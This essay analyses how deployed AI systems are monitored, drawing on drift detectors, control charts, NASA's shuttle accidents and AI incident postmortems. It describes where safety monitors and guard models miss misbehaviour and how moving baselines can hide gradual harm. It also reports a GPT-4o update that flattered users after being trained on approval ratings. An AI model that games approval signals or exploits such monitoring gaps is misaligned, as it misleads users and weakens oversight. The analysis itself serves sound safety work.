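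- The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with ranges that the designers set for a normal approach.
- The unusual-image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these falls outside the range typical of the training images.
- The internal-values monitor rejects a result if the network's internal values fall outside those it produced when it detected runways correctly.

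The operating-conditions monitor therefore applies a kind of specification limit to the inputs, and the unusual-image monitor applies a kind of control limit. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all the test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
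| Unusual images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The unusual-image monitor rejected 19.1% of the images. It caught errors on 4.1% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 3.9%, so on this test set knowing that an image was unusual was almost no help in predicting whether the network would get it wrong. The internal-values monitor did clearly better, and it is the only one of the three that uses the network's own behaviour. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images.

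Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and extra brightness, at three levels each. The unusual-image monitor now caught many more errors, often by rejecting everything. With the lightest noise, it rejected almost every image, even though the network was right on 68% of them.

For two of the medium-strength effects, the monitor's rejection rate did not track the network's error rate. Fog raised the error rate from 20.2% on undamaged images to 26.1%, and the rejection rate from 19.1% to 78.6%. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, to 38.6%, but left the rejection rate almost unchanged at 19.4%. An operator charting the rejection rate would have noticed the fog but not the blur, which caused more errors.

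Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is tolerable for this kind of damage because the damage is rare in practice. A monitor that checks only inputs can also act before the network produces an output. But they conclude that all the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Unusual prompts and unsafe conversations

Some language model researchers defend the assumption that unusual behaviour is unacceptable. *Trust The Typical* (2026) holds that prompts designed to break a model's safeguards are out of distribution by definition, because they have to deviate from natural language. This is plausible for a prompt padded with strings of odd characters, but less convincing for a dangerous question in plain English. It also gives no reason to think that a harmless user who writes oddly is a threat.

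*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether detecting unusual text helps monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. Guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe conversations, often missed such misbehaviour. The researchers added two types of detector for unusual text. One used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to a language model, and the other used the distance between the model's internal activations and those for familiar text. Adding one or both raised average recall by 4 to 7 percentage points.

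Unusual behaviour provides some information about harm, at least when a guard model already checks for harm directly. The improvement in recall is moderate, and recall doesn't count the harmless conversations that the extra detectors flag.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes methods for finding unusual inputs and adapts them to find wrong answers on reasoning tasks. The adapted methods consistently outperform those used for comparison. This fits earlier work on images by Guérin and colleagues, who noted that most of these techniques could look for errors without modification. They objected to scoring the techniques on anything other than finding errors, not to the techniques themselves.

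Monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, sometimes define unusual and unacceptable behaviour as the same thing. *TraceAegis* (2025) examines the order, inputs and outputs of an agent's tool calls to decide whether a run is "benign or abnormal". These labels don't cover a run that is abnormal but harmless, such as an agent's first use of a new calendar, or a harmful run that is normal for the agent, such as one that sends customers' records to the wrong address in the same way every day.

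### Alarms when nothing has changed

Other tools compare whole batches of data. One of the most widely used is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks adopted to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. The analyst divides a variable such as age into B bins. If pᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i and qᵢ is the share of the new batch, then

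PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of data in each bin across two samples. It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) measured how often PSI gives an alarm when nothing has changed. The simulation used a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 recorded features. Each day for 30 days, it drew a random batch from the dataset and compared it with the whole, using ten bins and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. Singh ran the simulation five times for each batch size.

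| Batch size | Expected PSI with no change | Average days with an alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The middle column comes from a formula. Two random samples from the same population never have exactly the same shares in every bin, so PSI is above zero even with no change. When the shares are close, ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ is roughly (pᵢ − qᵢ)/pᵢ, which turns PSI into a sum of squared differences. That sum behaves like a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. The average of such a variable equals its degrees of freedom, so

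expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, checked this with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples and ten bins. They report a simulated average of 0.0183, against 0.0180 in theory. (They give the sample size as 500, for which the formula gives 0.036. Both of their figures fit samples of 1,000.)

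With batches of 50, chance alone brings the expected PSI to 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2. Each feature would exceed the threshold on about 35% of days. With 14 independent features, at least one would raise an alarm practically every day, as Singh found.

The formula is less accurate in the middle of the table. It predicts about seven days with an alarm for batches of 100 and fewer than one for batches of 150, but Singh counted 29 and 12. Singh doesn't say how the 14 features combine into one daily alarm, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since counting an alarm on any feature is already about the most sensitive rule. Rare categories are a more likely cause. If a small batch contains nobody from some category, the logarithm is undefined, and software usually substitutes a tiny number that can inflate the index. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend having at least 400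 items in the smaller sample and at least five expected in every bin before relying on the chi-squared approximation.

The threshold is the more serious problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces the usual cut-offs to a rule of thumb by Lewis, which treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. The review also reports the criticism that these cut-offs are not adjusted for the sample size or the number of bins. By the same approximation, the limit that one feature would cross by chance on 5% of days is about 0.34 for batches of 50, 0.085 for batches of 200 and 0.002 for batches of 10,000. A fixed limit of 0.2 is therefore too low for batches of 50 and almost a hundred times too high for batches of 10,000.

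The threshold of 0.2 for the population stability index (PSI) is also not based on a judgement about harm. Suppose an assistant's users are split evenly between two languages, and the split becomes 72% to 28%. PSI for language is then 0.21, although the assistant may serve both groups equally well. If the share of conversations with a serious violation doubled from 0.40% to 0.80% in the weekly audit, PSI for violations would be about 0.003. It would not reach 0.2 until that share was roughly 7%.

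An operator could set a proper control limit for PSI by drawing many batches of the usual size from the reference data and choosing a threshold that few of them exceed. This would prevent most of the false alarms in Singh's simulation, but PSI would still test only for change.

Singh also tested real changes by gradually raising the ages in the data. With batches of 200 and an eventual shift of 20 years, PSI gave an alarm on 84% of the days after the change began. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave an alarm on 90% of those days, and maximum mean discrepancy gave none. These figures measure only how often each method detected the change in age. The simulation had no model making predictions, so it can't show whether older applicants would have led to more mistakes.

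### Control charts for radiology images

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), at the US Food and Drug Administration and two universities, applied Shewhart's method more directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They trained a network to turn each medical image into a list of numbers, measured how similar each image was to the average training image, and set control limits three standard deviations either side of the mean similarity.

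For single images, the method worked best when the difference was obvious. It flagged 98% of images that were not chest X-rays, such as CT scans and pictures of bones, and wrongly flagged about 1% of adult chest X-rays. It was less accurate at telling children's chest X-rays from adults', flagging 85% of the children's images and 15% of the adults'.

That 15% is more than the one in nine (about 11%) that Chebyshev's inequality allows beyond three standard deviations from the mean. The adult images in the test were supposed to be ordinary, but they evidently differed in mean or spread from the images used to set the limits. Limits computed from training data may need recalculating on data from where the system will run.

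Zamzmi and colleagues then simulated 60 days at a clinic that takes 100 images a day. In one simulation, up to 1% of each day's CT images showed the wrong viewing angle in the first month, and 3% to 5% did from day 31. A chart of daily averages gave an alarm on day 34 and then mostly stayed inside its limits, because a few odd images barely change the average of 100 images. They also tried a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up each day's departure from the average, minus a small allowance, so that small departures in the same direction eventually cross a limit. It gave an alarm two days after the change. In a similar simulation with images other than chest X-rays, it gave an alarm immediately.

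The CUSUM chart also quickly detected the arrival of children's X-rays, after some false alarms. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against concluding from such an alarm that the patients' age is the cause, because the clinic, the machine or the way staff took the images could produce the same signal. The researchers did not measure whether a diagnostic model made more mistakes on the flagged images, so the study supports using control charts to detect change but does not test whether that change is linked to harm. If the maker has approved a diagnostic tool only for adults, using it on a single child's X-ray breaches that limit, even if the chart shows no change.

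### Agents that learn from one another

An operator may also want a system's behaviour to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of five agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents had to answer 50 questions. The correct answer stayed the same for 40 of them and changed from time to time for the other ten, as it would for a question about the weather. Each agent began with some of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

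In one version, agents kept the first answer they learned. Their behaviour soon settled and then hardly varied, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. In another version, agents stored new answers and gave more weight to recent ones. They were considerably more accurate on the changing questions, although their behaviour never settled.

Helm and colleagues then applied control charts to the group that kept learning. They condensed all the agents' answers at each step into a single number and set limits three standard deviations either side of its average over a reference period. When they fixed the reference period at steps 100 to 300, the number gradually fell below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. When they used the latest 200 steps instead, it stayed mostly within the limits.

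Helm and colleagues call the fixed chart's alarms false. They were false warnings of harm, but they correctly showed that the behaviour had changed since the reference period. The moving baseline removed the alarms by redefining what counted as a change. Helm and colleagues also found that a moving baseline can miss gradual harmful change, as the earlier calculation with a slowly rising violation rate suggested. Accuracy against known answers distinguishes learning from deterioration in this experiment, but neither chart plotted it.

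The main experiments used five agents, one base model and a setting in which every agent could talk to every other. They show that monitoring against a fixed baseline can flag learning as a fault, but they do not show how often this would happen among agents doing varied work for real users.

### Scoring consistency and safety separately

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times.

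If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This measures how reliably the agent repeats an outcome, regardless of whether the outcome is desirable. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36.

A language model assessed safety by reading each run for violations of set rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation or charging the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations), where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one.

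Rabanser and colleagues average consistency with two other properties into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average, so they treat any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness, since an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with serious violations in 1%.

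Safety generally improved with model size, and the most capable recent models broke the rules least. But smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve the same problem. Choosing the most consistent agent would often have meant choosing a less safe one.

Consistency here means consistency across repeated runs under the same conditions, which is narrower than stability over months of use. The safety results also depend on a judge model and a small number of tasks. Even if all 130 airline runs by one agent had been free of violations, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be about 2% by the rule of three. That rule assumes independent runs, and five attempts at the same task are not independent.

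### Known labels and chosen shifts

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and decided what would change. An operator usually knows neither which answers are wrong nor what has changed, so figures from deployment can be very different.

Precision and recall depend on the mixture of inputs. Suppose half of the inputs to the classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary images are from classes it has never learned. A perfect detector of unfamiliar classes would catch 94% of the classifier's errors. If only 1% of the inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would catch 14%, because most errors would occur on ordinary images. The only difference between the two cases is the share of unfamiliar inputs, which the researcher sets in an experiment.

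Researchers also choose which kind of change to test, and may tune the monitor to it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, each with nine kinds of unusual or hostile image. Alarm thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using examples of the same problem they later tested. Adding examples of a mixture of other problems did not reliably make up for the lack of such examples. A monitor meant to catch unforeseen problems will therefore probably perform worse in use than in any test whose designers knew what problem to expect.

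The faults in tests of agents are often artificial as well. *TrajAD* (2026) creates its faulty examples by altering correct runs and letting the agent continue from there. This identifies the exact step where each run went wrong, which is valuable for training a detector. But real agents may fail in ways that nobody thought to include.

Outside the laboratory, the labels arrive late or not at all. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, used control charts to monitor the outlines that AI software draws on patients' scans in a Dutch radiotherapy department. In six months the charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one gradual drift. These counts show how often the software's results departed from their usual pattern, but somebody would have to go back to the scans to learn how many of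 the departures could have affected a patient's treatment.

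## What factories, hospitals and spaceflight show

After the US space shuttle accidents of 1986 and 2003, each of which killed a crew of seven, investigators reviewed the shuttle's records to learn which departures from the expected pattern had mattered. Both times they found that the fault had appeared on earlier flights and violated the shuttle's design requirements, and that NASA managers had come to accept it because those flights landed safely.

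### O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel cases stacked end to end, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found later that year that neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas even to touch the O-rings, so the original limit on erosion was in effect zero.

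On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. The managers who reviewed the next flight did not discuss the erosion. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as one that had no dependable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver.

After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more joints, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted erosion on future flights because of that 5% margin. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Thiokol had assumed in its calculation that the ring would seal, but it never did, and the gas eroded the second ring as well.

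In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to hold until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Another member of the Commission suggested that as experience of erosion went up, the criteria for flight had gone up too, and Mulloy agreed. Before Challenger's last flight, the reviewers did not hear about the constraint because staff had wrongly recorded the problem as closed.

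NASA used past behaviour as its safety limit without analysing it well enough to know whether it was stable. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints, which could blow holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could later reach the seals. As they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The process had clearly changed, and the cause was known. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable leak check.

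Managers also missed the effect of cold. The night before Challenger's launch, they looked at temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. Across all 24 flights, all four at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between booster cases, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. All four came after the increase in leak-check pressure, but among the 15 flights since that increase the chance is still about one in 90. The Commission's table puts Challenger's joints at 31°F, far below those of any earlier flight.

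Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round seems to make the next one safer. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are consistent with a chance of disaster of up to 12% per flight.

### Foam loss before the Columbia accident

Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch. The design requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, and the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter (the part that carried the crew) had to withstand only trivial impacts. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles per flight.

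The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the terms NASA used to sort such problems. An "in-family" problem was "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood", while an "out-of-family" problem fell outside the expected range or had not happened before. Like control limits, the terms separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. But "in-family" also covered performance outside the permitted limits if it had happened before and the programme approved, so a breach of the specification could become acceptable through repetition.

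Columbia returned from a November 1997 flight with 308 dents, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers compared the damage with that from 71 similar flights, judged it out-of-family and looked for a cause. They traced the extra damage to a new chemical for blowing the foam, which NASA had adopted to reduce its use of ozone-destroying gases. Over the next nine flights, they thinned the foam and drilled vent holes in it until the losses fell to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level of earlier flights, which had never met the requirement either.

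The largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts joining the orbiter to the tank. In October 2002, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece broke off and struck a booster. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from the ramp as an "in-flight anomaly", which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's next mission. Delaying launches would have threatened the International Space Station schedule, which headquarters was promoting with a countdown screensaver.

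At the review before the next launch, managers saw a slide that described the probability of losing foam from the ramp as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding such a loss at 99%. The Board later found seven losses from the ramp in the 72 flights with usable images, or about one in ten. In the seventh, on 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later.

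The six earlier losses had all ended safely, but six successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 39% each time. A count of safe landings also does not show how close some flights came to disaster. In 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and the exposed spot happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate. The shuttle's commander told the Board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

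### The normalization of deviance

The Board called this history "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that people gradually come to see a departure from the rules or the design as normal when nothing bad follows. Each departure they accept then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose Challenger as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three supposed rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had complied. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". This matters for the design of monitoring systems because it means that conscientious people can loosen a safety limit without breaking a rule. NASA's procedure allowed Mulloy's waivers,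 for example.

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan's account turns a series of irresponsible choices into an inevitable accident. NASA picked the booster design that ranked last of four on engineering, cut its spending on safety and launched Challenger against the advice of Thiokol's engineers. In Allinson's view, following procedure does not excuse the managers who kept that advice from their superiors. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but argues that people can follow rules while covering up what they know. He adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than it appeared.

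The Commission's evidence supports Meiksins on that point. The people who approved launches had come to accept O-ring erosion as normal, but some of those who studied the rings had not. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". In October, a colleague began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!"

Evidence for the theory beyond the shuttle is thin. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found 33 papers, most of them conceptual, that applied it to high-risk industries. The review also cites a count showing that NASA staff reported fewer anomalies in the years before each shuttle accident. The researchers who made the count thought that staff had got used to the problems rather than solved them. Vaughan largely wrote the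 eighth chapter of the Columbia report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the report does not independently confirm the theory. Studies that begin with a disaster also cannot show how often organisations tolerate a recurring fault without harm.

These disputes are about blame and how common the process is. Nobody in them denies that NASA's limit on erosion rose as the erosion got worse.

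### Two symbols on a hospital chart

Hospitals face a milder version of the problem every month, when their boards review dozens of measures against targets. Mohammed gives the example of a patient who recorded 26 daily blood pressures before starting treatment. The readings ranged from 142 to 194, with a median of 174. A control chart drawn from them correctly shows 174 as the patient's usual level, but every reading is above 135, the threshold doctors commonly use for high blood pressure at home.

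NHS England's "Making Data Count" programme teaches hospitals to put two symbols beside a control chart. The variation symbol shows whether the measure has changed. It is grey for common-cause variation, orange for a special-cause change for the worse and blue for one for the better. The assurance symbol shows whether the service can be expected to meet its target. It is a P if the whole range between the control limits meets the target, an F if the whole range misses it, and a question mark if the target lies between the limits, so the service will meet it in some months and miss it in others.

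Suppose a clinic must start treatment on time for at least 85% of its patients, and its figures for the past twelve months are 72, 74, 71, 73, 70, 72, 75, 73, 71, 72, 70 and 71%. The average is 72%. Successive months differ by 2.1 points on average, and dividing this by 1.128, as in Laney's method, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The control limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at about 66% and 78%. The variation symbol is grey because every month is inside the limits, and the assurance symbol is an orange F because the target is above the upper limit.

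A board that saw only a red mark for each missed target might demand an explanation for the fall from 75% to 73%. The two symbols together point instead to redesigning the process, such as by adding staff or removing a step before treatment. Raising the average to 85% would not be enough, because the clinic would still miss the target in about half of all months. It would have to average about 91% to get a P with the same month-to-month variation.

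The P is a coarse capability index. It appears when the average of the monthly figures is better than the target by at least three standard deviations, which is the same as a Cpk of at least 1. It does not assure individual patients of a short enough wait, since up to 15% of them can still wait too long in a month that meets the target.

Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, tested whether the training changed what boards see. Board members had attended a session of about 90 minutes, and analysts and other staff a day-long one. The researchers compared ten hospitals that had received the training with ten similar ones that had not. They examined 6,287 charts, using one set of board papers from before the training and one from at least six months after it.

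| | Control charts before | Control charts after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 89 of 1,235 (7%) | 328 of 1,567 (21%) |
| Comparison hospitals | 9 of 1,585 (0.6%) | 23 of 1,900 (1.2%) |

The effect was large but uneven. One trained hospital went from no control charts to 58 of 81 charts, while two others still had none. Kudrna and colleagues put the average difference between the groups at 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 27, although their figures for individual hospitals imply about 21. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to training. They heard about it through social media, email and personal contacts, so those that took part may already have been more interested in control charts.

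Only 63 of the 449 control charts in the study (14%) had a summary symbol, so most boards that saw a control chart had to work out for themselves whether the service could meet its target. The study counted charts but did not examine decisions, so it does not show that boards stopped reacting to routine variation or redesigned failing services. Kudrna and colleagues cite more direct evidence that the charts can improve care, a randomised trial in which using them was associated with fewer adverse outcomes after surgery.

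### Out of specification and out of trend

Drug manufacturers give the two kinds of signal different names. An out-of-specification result is a test result outside the limits the company has registered with the regulator. An out-of-trend result departs from the pattern of earlier results but may be well within those limits.

Suppose that a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on its label throughout a shelf life of 36 months. Ordinary batches start at 100% and lose 0.1 points a month, so they end at 96.4%. One batch loses 0.3 points a month. At its twelve-month test it contains 96.4%, which is within specification, but ordinary batches contain 98.8% at that age. At its present rate of loss, the batch will fall below 95% in its seventeenth month, with more than half its shelf life to go. A company that checked only the specification would learn of the problem when the tablets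 were already too weak.

US Food and Drug Administration guidance, issued in 2006 and revised in 2022, describes a two-phase investigation of out-of-specification test results. The laboratory first checks for its own errors, such as a faulty instrument or a wrong dilution. If it finds one, it can discard the result and repeat the test. Otherwise, the company extends the investigation to the production process. It may retest the batch, but it must set the number of retests in advance so that staff can't keep testing until the batch passes. If the failure is confirmed, the company rejects the batch but must still finish the investigation, because the same cause may have affected other batches.

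The European Union's manufacturing rules require companies to investigate out-of-trend results too. The batch in the example still meets its specification, so the company first has to find out whether the result is real, why the batch is losing strength and whether it will last until its expiry date. The company might shorten the shelf life or recall the batch before any tablet falls outside the specification.

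If every batch of a drug came out at 94%, another batch at 94% would fit the trend, but the company would still have to reject it for being outside the limit. At NASA, by contrast, repetition helped to get a fault reclassified from "anomaly" to "in-family".

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI model may be replaced before its baseline is complete. Mohammed's minimum of 20 to 25 points takes about five months of weekly audits, so an operator that replaces its model every three months would never finish a baseline for any version. It can sample daily instead, although weekday and weekend users may differ, or run the old and new versions side by side on similar traffic. The safety limit doesn't have this problem because it stays the same when the model changes, so in this respect the drug industry's specifications are a better guide for AI than the industry's trends.

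The older fields, however, were less stable than they appear. After the shuttle lost foam in October 2002, the slides used to clear it to fly again stated that the foam ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had. Any organisation that relies on its past record has to check that the record describes the current product, and an AI operator will have to check more often.

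Measurements of AI behaviour are usually less precise than NASA's were, but operators can collect far more of them. NASA engineers could measure an eroded O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, while an AI operator usually depends on a judge model that makes mistakes. But NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before Challenger, and it had usable pictures of the foam ramp from only 72 of 113 flights. An operator that audits 10,000 conversations a week can estimate its violation rate directly, so it has much less need to infer safety from the absence of a disaster.

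That advantage shrinks when users adapt. People who want forbidden answers look for weak points in an assistant and share what they find, whereas cold weather exposed the weak point in the O-rings by chance. A year without a serious failure is therefore weaker evidence about next year than it would be for a machine in an unchanging environment.

A specification is also easier to defend when experiments can show where to set it. Thiokol's engineers could cut material from an O-ring and see whether it still sealed, and trials on patients can show how strong a tablet needs to be. No comparable test shows whether an assistant's limit on rude or misleading answers should be 0.1% or 1.0%. Such a limit is closer to a policy choice, like a hospital's waiting-time target. That makes it easier to relax after a run of bad months, so operators have good reason to record who set it, why, and who approved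 each change.

The shuttle accidents forced NASA to stop flying and examine what it had accepted. Harm from an assistant may be spread across thousands of users, few of whom report it, so an operator could keep accepting a familiar fault for much longer. The Board found that NASA had a process for revising its hazard analyses when a design changed, but none for when a fault appeared in flight, a gap that could also let a fault go on being accepted. An AI operator that reviews safety only before each release has the same gap. Frequent releases can make it hard to notice, because every model gets a new review while a fault they all share counts as normal.

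## What incidents in deployed AI show

When a deployed AI system goes wrong, outsiders mostly depend on what the company that runs it chooses to publish, whereas investigators of the shuttle accidents could read NASA's internal records and question its managers. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of such failures that show what the company was measuring when the trouble began and, in most cases, how long the company took to notice it.

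### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had passed several checks, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but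 they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well.

The A/B test measured whether people preferred the new version to the old one, but no test measured how readily the model agreed with people when it shouldn't. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But it set no numerical limit, and no test result could have blocked the release for breaking the rule.

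The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If a model learns to win approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

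By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update belongs under "unstable and unacceptable" in the table of four combinations, and OpenAI responded correctly for that category by containing the harm before looking for the cause.

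Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o brought back its baseline, but doesn't show that this baseline was acceptable. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company published no sycophancy rate for either version. If the earlier model already flattered people too often, the rollback made ChatGPT's behaviour stable again but still unacceptable.

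OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. This is an improvement, but a tester who finds a model odd may have noticed a harmless change. The most useful response is to measure the suspected fault, for instance by having people read a few hundred answers from each version and count how often the model endorses a bad plan.

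### Three server faults at Anthropic

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour for everyone at once, which helped people notice it. Faults that affect only some requests can last much longer. In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, began complaining that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in its infrastructure.

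Three infrastructure bugs caused performance issues in Anthropic's Claude models. The first was a routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted some of the output. The third was a compiler error on Google's TPU chips, in the step where the software picks out the most likely next words.

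The routing error began on 5 August, according to the timeline in snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. A timeline on the website FAUN.dev gives the dates of the fixes. Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. It finished correcting the routing on Google's cloud service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had marked the incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the Amazon fix.

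A fault like the routing error can go undetected in an overall average. Suppose that users normally mark 5% of answers as bad, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The upper control limit is then 5.9%. A fault that doubles the complaint rate on the requests it affects raises the overall rate to only 5.05% if it affects 1% of requests, and to 5.8%, still within the limits, if it affects 16%.

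On a chart of only the affected requests, the same fault would raise complaints from 5% to 10%. Anthropic ran Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so it could chart each family separately. That would help detect a compiler error on one family, but a routing error calls for a breakdown by server configuration. An operator could also send the same test questions to every group of servers each hour. Any difference between the groups would then come from the servers or from chance, not from a change in what users were asking.

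The monitoring here rightly checked for changes in quality, but its measure was too noisy to detect the change for about three weeks. The service was clearly unstable. Anthropic also treated this as unacceptable, because its standard is that changes to its infrastructure should not affect Claude's answers, and it conceded that it had not met that standard. It did not publish a figure for normal quality or for the largest drop it would tolerate, so outsiders can't tell when in August the service became unacceptable.

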